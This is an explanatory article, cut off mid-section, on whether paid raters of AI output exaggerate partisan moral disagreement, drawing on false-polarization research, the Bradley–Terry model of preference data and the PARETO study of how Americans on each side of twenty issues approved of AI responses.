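# Do human feedback raters exaggerate or misrepresent partisan moral disagreement?

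## What would it mean for a rater pool to exaggerate partisan disagreement?

Human feedback raters are people, usually paid, who judge the output of AI models. They compare answers, score them for helpfulness or harm, and flag text they find offensive. Developers use these judgments to train and test models. The raters who contribute to one such exercise are its rater pool. Like any group of adults, they have political views, which may matter a good deal when they judge whether an answer about abortion or policing is fair, but hardly matter when they judge whether a piece of code runs.

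Psychologists and political scientists have found that partisans tend to overestimate how much they disagree, an error called false polarization. If this error gets into the ratings, the developer's data could show the two sides further apart than they are, or show one side holding a view that few of its members hold. Most of the evidence concerns Democrats and Republicans in the United States, and it may not apply to countries with other party systems.

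### From a comparison to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees a prompt and two responses, and picks one. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why the method works.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asks a model whether it knows who the South African president is. One response is just a name, Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the longer one. What goes into the dataset is the prompt, the winner and the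 loser, and a large collection of such records is what developers call preference data. (The term also covers records of how highly raters scored each response.)

These records contain rather little information. A rater may prefer one response to the other even when both are bad. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. A rater who slightly prefers a response then counts the same as one who finds the alternative appalling. The choice of pair also affects how much partisan disagreement appears. Democrats and Republicans may have no reason to choose differently between two responses with the same slant, but they are more likely to split when the responses have opposite slants.

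Human raters still do this work, though AI models now supply part of the feedback, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how much. Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document it published about the models' testing.

To get from many comparisons to something a computer can optimize, developers usually assume that each response has a hidden score, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

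$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give exactly the same 73%, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores and never their absolute level.

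In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 raters out of 100 chose A, the best fit puts A about one point above B. In practice, the developer takes a language model, replaces its final output layer with a component that produces a single number, and adjusts the whole model until its numbers fit the raters' choices. The resulting reward model predicts how highly raters would score a response, including responses that no rater ever saw. The developer then trains the AI model to produce responses with high predicted scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

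The formula contains no term for who the raters were or why they chose as they did. Suppose eight of the 73 raters who prefer A choose B instead because A sounds to them like something the other party would say. A now wins 65 times out of 100, and the fitted difference falls from about 1.0 to about 0.6. A reward model trained on those choices cannot distinguish the eight from raters who found A less helpful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many people's comparisons yields a score that depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and on the model and loss function used to fit them, so the score is not a neutral "human preference".

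Some ratings are never used to train a reward model. For example, a team building a filter for offensive comments may ask five people about each comment and keep the majority answer or average their scores. The combined label is the single value that replaces the separate judgments, whether it comes from a vote, an average or a fitted model. It also doesn't show who gave which judgment.

### The actual, the recorded and the perceived gap

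Fernbach and Van Boven (2021), in *False polarization*, call the term in their title somewhat misleading, because polarization in the United States is real and people are wrong only about its size. Markant and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance*, add to the definition that people see other groups as less diverse than they are, as well as more extreme. This matters for ratings because raters often have to estimate what share of a group holds a view. Someone who thinks Republicans are all alike will not easily guess that half of them approve of something.

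Authors use the related term meta-perception in two ways. *The evolving study of political polarization* uses it broadly, for a person's belief about what another group thinks. Fernbach and Van Boven use it only for beliefs about how the other side feels about one's own side. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) studies an even more specific case, how much partisans believe their opponents hate them. The broad sense is the useful one for ratings because it covers whether a Democrat can predict which answers Republicans would accept. A Democrat could be roughly right about that and still be badly wrong about how much Republicans hate Democrats.

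To keep the quantities separate, suppose a user asks an AI model whether it is wrong for a landlord to turn away tenants with criminal records. The model responds that a blanket refusal is wrong, but that a landlord may fairly weigh a recent violent offense. Suppose also that 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans would approve of this response, given time to think and no hint of its source. A rater pool then judges the response, and a survey asks members of both parties to guess the two percentages.

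| | Democrats who approve | Republicans who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual (considered judgments) | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Recorded (the rater pool's data) | 76% | 40% | 36 points |
| Perceived (people's average guesses) | 85% | 25% | 60 points |

The actual gap is the difference between the parties' considered judgments, the recorded gap is the difference in the dataset, and the perceived gap is the difference people believe exists. False polarization is the amount by which the perceived gap exceeds the actual gap, here 40 points. A rater pool exaggerates partisan disagreement when the recorded gap exceeds the actual gap, here by 16 points. One does not follow from the other, because every rater in a pool could be badly wrong about the other party while the pool's data stayed accurate.

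A pool misrepresents a party when it gets that party's view wrong, whatever happens to the gap. Had the pool recorded 55% approval among Democrats and 35% among Republicans, the gap would have been exactly right at 20 points. Yet the data would show about two Republicans in three withholding approval from a response that half of them accept. The arithmetic is simple. If $e_D$ and $e_R$ are the errors in the recorded shares for Democrats and Republicans, then

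$$\text{recorded gap} - \text{actual gap} = e_D - e_R$$

so an error that hits both parties equally cancels out of the gap and stays in the shares. In the table, $e_D$ is +6 and $e_R$ is −10, and the difference is the 16 points of exaggeration. Anyone who checks a dataset only by comparing the size of the gap will miss the errors that cancel.

Errors can also shrink the gap. If a fifth of the raters in each party answered by tossing a coin, the recorded shares would be 66% and 50%, and the gap would fall to 16 points. Careless rating tends to make the parties look more alike, and it could hide some exaggeration that comes from another source.

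The weak point in this scheme is the word "considered", because nobody can look up the actual gap, and for some questions it may not be well defined. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF rests on three assumptions, namely that a person has a preference about a given response, that the rating task captures it, and that combining ratings recovers the truth when people disagree. They dispute the first two. People often answer without a settled opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. One PRISM rater gave the same neutral response to "Is Kanye a good role model?" a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. If one person's view can move that far, a difference of a few points between a recorded gap and an estimate of the actual one is weak evidence of exaggeration. Researchers can still compare the gap across conditions, either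 by showing raters the same text with and without a party label or by comparing a pool's ratings with those of a broader sample. A change in the gap is evidence of distortion even when its true size is unknown.

### How an error could get in

A rater pool can exaggerate partisan disagreement most obviously through the choice of raters and items. *Whose Ground is More Truth?* (2026), which discusses annotation in political science, holds that annotators bring perspectives shaped by who they are whenever a task touches political or social identity. If a recruitment platform attracts unusually committed partisans, their honest judgments will be further apart than those of ordinary Democrats and Republicans. Even with representative raters, the choice of items can exaggerate disagreement, because a research team that wants to study disagreement will naturally pick prompts that divide people.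 The recorded shares may then be right for every prompt, but the average gap will still be a poor guide to how the parties differ over everything users ask. Neither kind of selection requires anyone to hold a false belief about anyone else, so both can produce exaggeration without false polarization.

The source penalty is the drop in a rating caused by who the rater thinks produced the text, with the text held fixed. It is triggered by a party cue, which is a label or hint that links the text to a political side, such as an explicit party label or possibly a phrase that one party uses more than the other. If Republicans mark down the landlord response because it sounds Democratic to them, and Democrats do not, the gap between their ratings widens. A rater's beliefs about the out-party (the party the rater opposes) may well contribute, because someone who thinks the other side is extreme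 may read a mild sentence as a sign of an extreme position. Plain dislike could have the same effect, though, so a source penalty does not by itself prove false polarization.

The last way a rater pool can exaggerate partisan disagreement is through raters' guesses about the other side. Recruiting members of every relevant group is slow and expensive, so some teams ask the raters they have to predict how another group would judge an item. Such a prediction is a vicarious rating, while a rater's own judgment of the item is a first-person rating. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) introduced the idea of vicarious offense for this purpose. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) compares, for example, Republicans' predictions for Democrats with Democrats' own ratings.

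The difference between them decides where false polarization can do harm. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, put it in statistical terms: a first-person rating measures something, while a vicarious rating only estimates it. Asked "do you approve of this response?", a Democrat can answer truthfully while believing that hardly any Republican would agree, because the belief is no part of the answer. Asked "what share of Republicans would approve?", the same Democrat has nothing to offer except the belief. Amin and colleagues write a single guess as

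$$\text{guess} = \text{true share} + \text{representation error} + \text{processing error} + \text{noise}$$

Representation error comes from having the wrong people in mind, as when a Democrat pictures the Republicans who appear on television. Processing error comes from mistakes in turning that picture into a number, such as projecting one's own standards onto the people in it. Noise averages out as more raters guess, but an error that the raters share does not. If Democrats on average put Republican approval of the landlord response at 25% when it is actually 50%, asking a thousand more Democrats will make the average more precise but won't correct it.

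Vicarious ratings do not necessarily exaggerate partisan disagreement. Raters can also project their own views onto others and guess too small a gap, which may partly offset any exaggeration. Researchers need to check these guesses against what members of the group say for themselves.

First-person ratings can also reflect raters' beliefs about the other side, which a party cue or the instructions can bring in. A question like "would most people find this harmful?" looks like a request for the rater's own judgment but asks for a guess about others. Raters told to judge whether a response is politically neutral also need some idea of what the other side would object to. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values as an open question. When the instructions call for a view of the other party, even a rater who follows them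 faithfully may record a misperception.

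## How far do partisans exaggerate each other's moral views?

Psychologists have measured how accurately partisans judge each other's moral views, mostly by studying American volunteers and survey panelists who were not rating AI output. They found large errors, but some of the error comes from how researchers asked the question, and later work allows a rough estimate of how much.

### Five moral foundations

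Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, divides moral concerns into five kinds, or foundations. Harm covers compassion for people who suffer, and fairness covers rights and justice. Loyalty covers patriotism and standing by one's group, authority covers respect for tradition and social order, and purity covers disgust and the sense that the body is sacred. In earlier surveys, American liberals gave more weight than conservatives to harm and fairness, which mainly concern the treatment of individuals. Conservatives gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, which bind people into groups.

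In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) tested whether people know about these differences and whether they overstate them. Their 2,212 participants were American visitors to Project Implicit, a psychology research website. Of these, 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative. They all answered questions from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has two parts. In one, people rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone did something disgusting, is to their judgments of right and wrong. In the other, they rate how much they agree with moral statements. Both parts use a six-point scale.

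The researchers wrote three versions of each part, asking participants to answer as themselves, as "a typical liberal" or as "a typical conservative". To keep the session short, they randomly assigned each person four of the six questionnaires. Answering as a typical liberal or conservative is effectively a vicarious rating, and comparing those answers with the ones liberals and conservatives gave for themselves shows how accurate it was.

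Take the relevance of harm, a score that averages several questions. Liberals scored 4.00 when they answered for themselves and conservatives scored 3.43, so the actual gap was 0.57 points. Participants who answered as a typical liberal scored 3.77, and those who answered as a typical conservative scored 2.46. The perceived gap was therefore 1.31 points, more than twice the actual one. Subtracting the errors, as with the rater pool earlier, shows where the extra came from. The guesses were 0.23 too low for liberals and 0.97 too low for conservatives:

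$$1.31 - 0.57 = (-0.23) - (-0.97) = 0.74$$

Participants underrated both groups' concern about harm, but the error was about four times as large for conservatives. Conservatives rated harm as the most relevant of the five moral foundations, but participants answering as a typical conservative put it fourth.

The other foundations show a similar pattern. The table gives the gaps in relevance scores. Liberals score higher on harm and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity.

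| Relevance of | Actual gap | Gap guessed by everyone | By liberals | By moderates | By conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.57 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 1.57 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Authority | 0.43 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 1.53 |

Participants correctly judged which side cares more about each moral concern, but they overstated all ten gaps between liberals and conservatives across the two parts of the questionnaire, by between 0.45 and 0.90 points each. The overstatement did not depend much on the size of the actual gap, so the smallest gaps were exaggerated most in proportion. Liberals and conservatives barely differ on the relevance of loyalty, for example, but participants guessed a gap nearly five times the real one.

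Graham and colleagues also compared the guesses with the answers of people who had placed themselves at the two ends of a seven-point political scale. In their sample, the guessed gap was larger than the gap between these extreme liberals and extreme conservatives on all ten measures. Participants were therefore exaggerating even if they took "a typical conservative" to mean a party-line conservative rather than an average one.

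Partisans also exaggerated their own side's views. Liberals overestimated the typical liberal's concern for harm and fairness by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), and underestimated the typical liberal's concern for loyalty, authority and purity by 0.62. Conservatives underestimated the typical conservative's concern for harm and fairness by 0.34, and overestimated the typical conservative's concern for loyalty, authority and purity by the same amount. A low opinion of one's opponents cannot explain these errors. Asking raters to speak for their own party instead of the other one could therefore still produce a stereotype.

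Liberals were the least accurate group overall. They underestimated conservatives' concern for harm and fairness by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 for moderates and 0.34 for conservatives. Conservatives made the best guesses about harm and fairness, and moderates made the best guesses about the other three foundations. However, conservatives overstated the gap in the relevance of purity more than liberals did. Their guess of 0.58 for the gap in harm was nearly perfect only because they underestimated both groups' concern by about the same amount.

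It is unclear how far this ranking applies to the country as a whole. The participants were volunteers with a median age of 28, and Graham and colleagues note that the conservatives among them may have known more liberals than most conservatives do. The exaggeration itself seems more robust, since it appeared at all seven points of the political scale and again when the researchers compared the guesses with a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people. However, the results are more than a decade old and concern liberals and conservatives, who do not correspond exactly to Democrats and Republicans.

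### Who would approve of embezzlement?

Someone could misjudge how much conservatives care about purity and still know that they condemn theft. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024) studied the second, more basic kind of belief in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*. They asked 515 Democrats and 185 Republicans what percentage of each party finds six things acceptable: tax fraud, embezzlement, animal abuse, wrongful imprisonment, watching child pornography and cheating on a spouse.

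On average, participants thought 22.8% of their opponents would approve. In a separate survey of 641 Democrats and Republicans, fewer than 5% on either side approved of any of the six.

People sometimes give survey answers they don't quite believe in order to insult the other party. To discourage this, the researchers offered half the participants a 50-cent bonus if their estimates came within five points of the truth. The offer lowered estimates about opponents by about three points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The bonus was small, but Puryear and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger payments had little more effect. Most participants probably believed something close to their estimates, or at least had no better number in mind.

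Participants also greatly overestimated approval within their own party, putting it at 13.2%, and this may be the more telling figure. If the true figure is 5%, they overestimated approval by about 18 points among opponents and about 8 points among allies. Only the difference, a little under 10 points, is specific to the other party.

Puryear and colleagues also tried to correct the error. They told 326 people that they were about to chat online with a political opponent called TeresaJ. Some learned that TeresaJ condemned all six wrongs, others that she condemned one of them, and a control group learned nothing about her moral views. Everyone then estimated approval of these wrongs in each party. The control group put approval among opponents at 15.4%. Those who saw all six answers put it at 8.5%, and those who saw only one put it at 16.3%, no better than the control group.

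This is a large effect from very little information, because one stranger's answers are almost no evidence of what tens of millions of voters believe. A belief that moves that far on so little evidence was probably a loose impression that participants turned into a number when asked. Raters who have to guess the other party's views may be doing much the same. The experiment measured the change within a single session, so it does not show how long the correction lasts.

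### Averages, stereotypes and the spread within a party

Someone asked to answer as "a typical conservative" has to represent a whole group as one imaginary person. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024), in *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, suspected that such requests elicit stereotypes. They asked people for their own position on abortion access, border control or gun control, on an 11-point scale. Participants then placed 20 tokens on the same scale to show where 20 Democrats stood, and did the same for 20 Republicans. The placements measured where participants thought the average member of each party stood and how much they thought members of the same party differed. The five studies included 9,405 American adults.

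Most surprisingly, in a sample of 2,069 people matched to the population on age, gender, education, region and race, Democrats on average misplaced the average Republican by only 0.07 points, and Republicans on average misplaced the average Democrat by 0.02. Individuals still made errors, but they overestimated extremity about as often as they underestimated it.

The real spread of positions within each party was more than twice as wide as the one people drew. Democrats underestimated the standard deviation of Republicans' positions by 1.46 points, and Republicans underestimated that of Democrats' positions by 1.59. Both groups underestimated the spread within their own party by nearly as much.

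People who know each party's average position can still show a lot of false polarization when they estimate percentages, if they underestimate how much members of the same party differ. Suppose that Democrats average 3 and Republicans average 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, that positions in each party follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.8, and that everyone above 5 approves of some response. About 24% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans then approve, a gap of 52 points. Someone who knows both averages but thinks the standard deviation is 1.3 will expect 6% of Democrats and 94% of Republicans to approve, a gap of 88 points.

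Dias and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that people consistently exaggerate how extreme the average partisan is, but another of their studies supports this less strongly. They randomly assigned participants either to place tokens or to give a single number for each party. The single numbers implied a gap of 5.7 to 6.4 points between the parties, and the tokens implied 4.8 to 5.2. The actual gap ranged from 3.0 to 3.7 across the three issues. Using tokens therefore removed perhaps two fifths of the exaggeration.

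This study used an online convenience sample rather than a matched one, which may explain why its participants exaggerated more. If so, its results could be the better guide to rater pools, because researchers also hire annotators through online work platforms.

Dias and colleagues think that extreme examples come to mind first. Participants tended to place their most extreme tokens at the start, whichever party they were describing. Someone who has to give one quick number may consider only those extreme examples, but having 19 more tokens to place forces them to think of other people.

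Their challenge affects the size of the exaggeration that Graham and colleagues found. The moral questionnaire might well produce smaller gaps if it used tokens, but nobody can infer how much smaller from three policy issues. The finding that people stereotype their own side is now better supported, since Dias and colleagues saw the same thing with a different method. For AI ratings, the artificial format is often the relevant one, because a rater who has to say whether Republicans would find a comment offensive gives one quick answer about a whole party. If such questions bring out stereotypes, the dataset will contain them.

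How much partisans appear to exaggerate also depends on the benchmark. In *A political spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) asked 508 Americans to place the average Democratic and Republican voter on a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Most guesses were fairly close to where party members had placed themselves. The clearest exaggeration came from strong Democrats, who placed Republicans too far to the right. Every group placed Democrats as less liberal than Democrats placed themselves.

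But the same participants, especially those on the right, took more moderate positions on ten specific policy statements than their self-placement suggested. Someone could therefore know that Republicans call themselves conservative and still misjudge what they would say about a particular policy. Raters judge particular responses, so knowing how partisans describe themselves may not help much.

### Why guesses about rare views run high

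The 23% figure for blatant wrongs has a different problem. People overestimate small percentages of almost anything. About 3% of Americans live in New York City, but the average guess in a YouGov poll was 30%, according to Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) analyzed 100,170 estimates of group sizes from 22 countries and found that people make the same errors about passport holders and washing machine owners as about racial groups.

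An earlier paper, Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, describes how this could happen even to someone with accurate information. A person who is unsure about a share combines what they have seen with a general expectation about how large groups usually are, and this pulls a small share upward and a large one downward. The model uses log-odds. The odds of a share $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a share of 20% has odds of 0.25, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. If $L$ stands for log-odds, then

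$$L(\text{guess}) = \gamma \, L(\text{perceived share}) + (1-\gamma)\, L(\text{typical share})$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight that people give to their own information. The less certain they are, the lower $\gamma$ is, and the closer the guess moves to the typical share. Landy and colleagues applied the model to a survey of 11,527 people in 14 countries. The typical error fell from 17 percentage points to 6 once they allowed for this pull.

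Suppose that 4% of each party approves of embezzlement, that everyone perceives this correctly, and that the typical share is 50%. The formula then gives a guess of 13% with $\gamma$ at 0.6, very close to what participants said about their own party, and 22% with $\gamma$ at 0.4, very close to what they said about their opponents. Because the two values of $\gamma$ were picked to match, the calculation cannot show that this is what happened. It does show that people could give these answers simply because they knew less about their opponents than about their allies, without thinking any worse of them. Landy and colleagues similarly point out that when people who feel threatened by minorities overestimate the size of those groups, the cause could be either bias or greater uncertainty.

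Puryear and colleagues acknowledge that people overestimate small percentages, and respond with data from Twitter. In 5.8 million tweets by 5,806 partisans, words such as "rapist" and "thief" became more common in tweets about political targets than in tweets about celebrities. This is a rather weak answer, because calling a senator a thief is little evidence of how many ordinary voters the writer thinks would approve of theft.

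Better evidence comes from another of their studies, which didn't require anyone to estimate a percentage. They asked 346 partisans whether the average Democrat and the average Republican would call each of seven wrongs acceptable or immoral. Participants expected the average member of their own party to condemn 6.62 of the seven, almost the same number they condemned themselves (6.60), but expected the average opponent to condemn only 5.28. For instance, 38% of the Democrats thought the average Republican finds cheating on a spouse acceptable, while 11% of the Republicans in the sample did.

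People's tendency to overestimate small percentages cannot easily explain this result, since they did not overestimate the percentage for their own party. A choice between "acceptable" and "immoral" may well encourage stereotypes or insults, and this study offered no bonus for accuracy. Some distrust of the other party still seems to remain after the correction for small percentages, but the 23% figure is a poor measure of how much.

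Other studies also suggest that the pull toward typical values explains only part of the exaggeration. Ahler and Sood (2017) found in *The Parties in our Heads* that people think 38% of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year, when about 2% do. Their experiments indicated that such errors are specific to the parties and don't come from general trouble with numbers. People also made larger errors about the out-party. These beliefs concern who belongs to a party, though, rather than what its members find right or wrong.

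Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that rare groups also stand out in perception and memory. When they showed people sets of faces of which 45% were Black, the average estimate was over 50%, which a bias toward 50% cannot explain. Outrageous opinions may stand out in the same way, making one opponent who defends something appalling easier to remember than many who do not. The experiments used only faces, so this is speculative.

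A further result comes closer to moral views. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* reports that Democrats and Republicans both rated the importance of democratic principles, such as elections free of fraud, at about 90 out of 100. But in one study Democrats thought their own side valued these principles 32 points more than Republicans did, and in another they thought the gap was 39 points. A pull toward the middle of the scale could produce a 39-point gap on its own only if Democrats judged their own party almost perfectly and knew practically nothing about Republicans. More likely, they had a wrong idea of Republicans.

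Uncertainty that pulls every guess toward the same middle value can't explain the results on moral foundations either. Conservatives rated the relevance of purity at 3.02 and participants guessed 3.38, while liberals rated it at 2.33 and participants guessed 2.06. To pull the guesses in these directions, the middle value would have to be both above 3.02 and below 2.33, which is impossible.

### The disagreement that remains

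Even without any exaggeration, the parties would be far apart on some moral questions. In the study by Graham and colleagues, conservatives averaged 3.04 on agreement with statements about purity, and liberals averaged 1.63. Given the spread of the answers, and assuming they follow bell curves, a randomly chosen conservative would score higher than a randomly chosen liberal about 83% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. On how relevant harm is to moral judgments, the liberal would score higher about 68% of the time. So if liberal and conservative raters disagree more about a response on sexual morality than about one on cruelty, their ratings may accurately reflect their views.

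Partisan gaps on policy are also uneven. Dias and colleagues measured actual gaps of 3.0 to 3.7 points on abortion, border control and guns, about a third of the scale. By contrast, Sabin-Miller and colleagues found that people from left to right gave fairly similar answers about whether global trade benefits everyone. On abortion, liberals clustered tightly around one position while conservatives spread out widely, so a single "conservative view" would misrepresent many conservatives even if it got their average right.

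The parties really are hostile to each other too, and people do not always exaggerate that hostility. Shortly before the 2020 election, Democrats gave Republicans an average of 19 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and Republicans gave Democrats 18. Lees and colleagues found that partisans' guesses of these ratings were accurate on average. After the election, both sides warmed slightly toward each other, but people thought the other side had grown colder, and the typical guess was about 7 points too low.

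## How much do the parties differ when they rate AI responses?

Participants in the studies discussed so far described themselves or each other. In two large American studies, participants instead judged AI responses to political questions, which is closer to what a feedback rater does. In one study they mainly rated whether they approved of a response, and in the other they rated which party it favored.

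### Twenty issues and 1,600 responses

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected judgments from 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They released the results as the PARETO dataset.

For nearly every issue, they took ten questions from Reddit and edited them lightly. Two were neutral, and the rest leaned for or against a policy, some strongly. One of the milder ones was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

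Each question had eight responses of about 150 words. Five were the ordinary answers of OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one response arguing for the policy, one arguing against it and one balanced response. The researchers told it to state the one-sided arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters. The balanced response gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs, without taking a side.

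For each of four issues, participants gave their own position and then read one AI response, without knowing which model had written it or what instructions the model had. They rated how strongly they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale, which produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted the answers to scores from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with "neither agree nor disagree" at 0.5 and the other two answers in between.

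An approval score of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that 68% of people approved. A group would score 0.68 if 72% of its members agreed and the rest were neutral, but also if 68% agreed strongly and 32% disagreed strongly.

The researchers compared people by their position on the issue, regardless of party. On abortion, the "conservative side" means everyone who said it should be illegal in all or most cases, including any Democrats.

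### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues wanted to test political neutrality by what people on each side think of a response. They look for the response that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible, which they call the response of maximum equal approval. A small gap in approval between the sides is not enough, because a model could achieve that with answers that everybody dislikes.

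Suppose an AI model could give four responses to a question about rent control, and people on each side score them as follows.

| Response | Supporters of rent control | Opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for it | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Argues against it | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Presents both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Declines to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The refusal has the smallest difference in approval between the two sides, but both sides prefer the response that presents both cases, so the refusal is eliminated. The other three responses remain because switching from any of them to another response would lower approval on at least one side. Economists call such a set of options the Pareto frontier. Of these three, the one that presents both cases has the smallest difference, so it is the response of maximum equal approval.

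In symbols, let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' scores for a response $y$, and let $\mathcal{P}$ be the Pareto frontier. The chosen response is

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

which means the response on the frontier for which the difference is smallest. One could also minimize the ratio between the scores, or pick the response whose lower score is highest. If the frontier is continuous and includes responses that favor each side, all three rules pick the single point where the scores are equal. With only eight responses to choose from they could disagree, but in PARETO the results hardly changed.

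The measure gives both sides equal weight, however many people belong to each. It rewards approval rather than accuracy, which is one reason the researchers chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, over factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. A developer could use the same rule to combine ratings from two groups, but the researchers use it only to measure how close the two sides can get.

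### What the two sides approved of

These are the average approval scores over the 20 issues. The last column is the number of issues on which each type of response achieved maximum equal approval.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
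| Claude's ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini's ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama's ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |

The two sides' ratings of the one-sided responses differed by a little over a quarter of the scale, a clear gap but a modest one for people who had just taken opposite positions on the issue. On average, participants rated a response that argued flatly against their position just below neutral. Only 14% of participants who read a one-sided response rejected it strongly, giving it an average of 0.25 or less across the seven statements. If half of all readers of one-sided responses were opponents and all the low scores came from them, fewer than 30% of opponents rejected the response that strongly.

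The gap between the parties almost disappeared when they rated balanced responses. Giving each side the same number of words did not guarantee this, since one side might have distrusted AI more or thought that GPT had chosen weak arguments for its position. Both sides also approved of balanced responses only slightly less than responses that argued their own case, with approval falling by about 8%.

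The ordinary answers of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama appealed more to liberals than to conservatives, with gaps between a fifth and just over two fifths as large as the gap for an openly liberal response. Later models may lean differently. Grok's scores from the two sides were almost equal, but only because it appealed more to liberals on some issues, such as abortion and affirmative action, and more to conservatives on others, such as deportation and taxes on the wealthy. Averaging gaps over many issues can hide large gaps in opposite directions. Grok reached the Pareto frontier on just one of the 20 issues.

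Every issue had at least one type of response that scored above 0.60 on both sides. The best responses on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech reached 0.70 on both. It was harder to satisfy both sides on abortion and healthcare. On abortion, people on the conservative side approved of the balanced response 26% less than the response that argued their own case. On moving money from the police to social services, the liberal side approved of the balanced response 14% less than the one that argued theirs.

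These figures for single issues are much less precise than the overall averages. Each type of response had about 186 readers per issue, or roughly 93 on each side. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is typical for a five-point scale, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about 0.09. The drop on police funding could therefore be an ordinary drop enlarged by chance, but the one on abortion is probably real.

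Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. Some comments support this. One participant who read the balanced response on school vouchers wrote that there were no two sides to consider because the other side was simply wrong. But the balanced response also gave each argument only a short paragraph, and people who liked it praised its clarity less often than people who liked the one-sided responses did. Some of the drop may therefore have come from people seeing a shorter, weaker version of their own side's case.

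A large drop also does not mean that raters are exaggerating. Someone who believes that abortion is the killing of a child can think carefully about a response that gives both positions equal space and still find it seriously wrong. In that case, the gap in the ratings reflects real moral disagreement.

A few of the comments show signs of the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as slanted against them. Only 4% of the participants who read a balanced response, roughly 150 people, gave it a very low score. An AI model classified 45% of their comments as complaints that the response was one-sided or unbalanced. In an earlier essay, *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) expected this effect to keep approval low even for the best responses. He thought the best answer to a question as heated as whether the war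 in Gaza is a genocide might win the approval of only 20% of each side. PARETO did not include that question, but on its 20 American issues the effect seems to have been much weaker than he feared.

### Approval, fairness and emotional awareness

The result also depends on the rating question. When participants rated a balanced response instead of one that argued their own side, agreement with "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2% on average, compared with 8% for approval.

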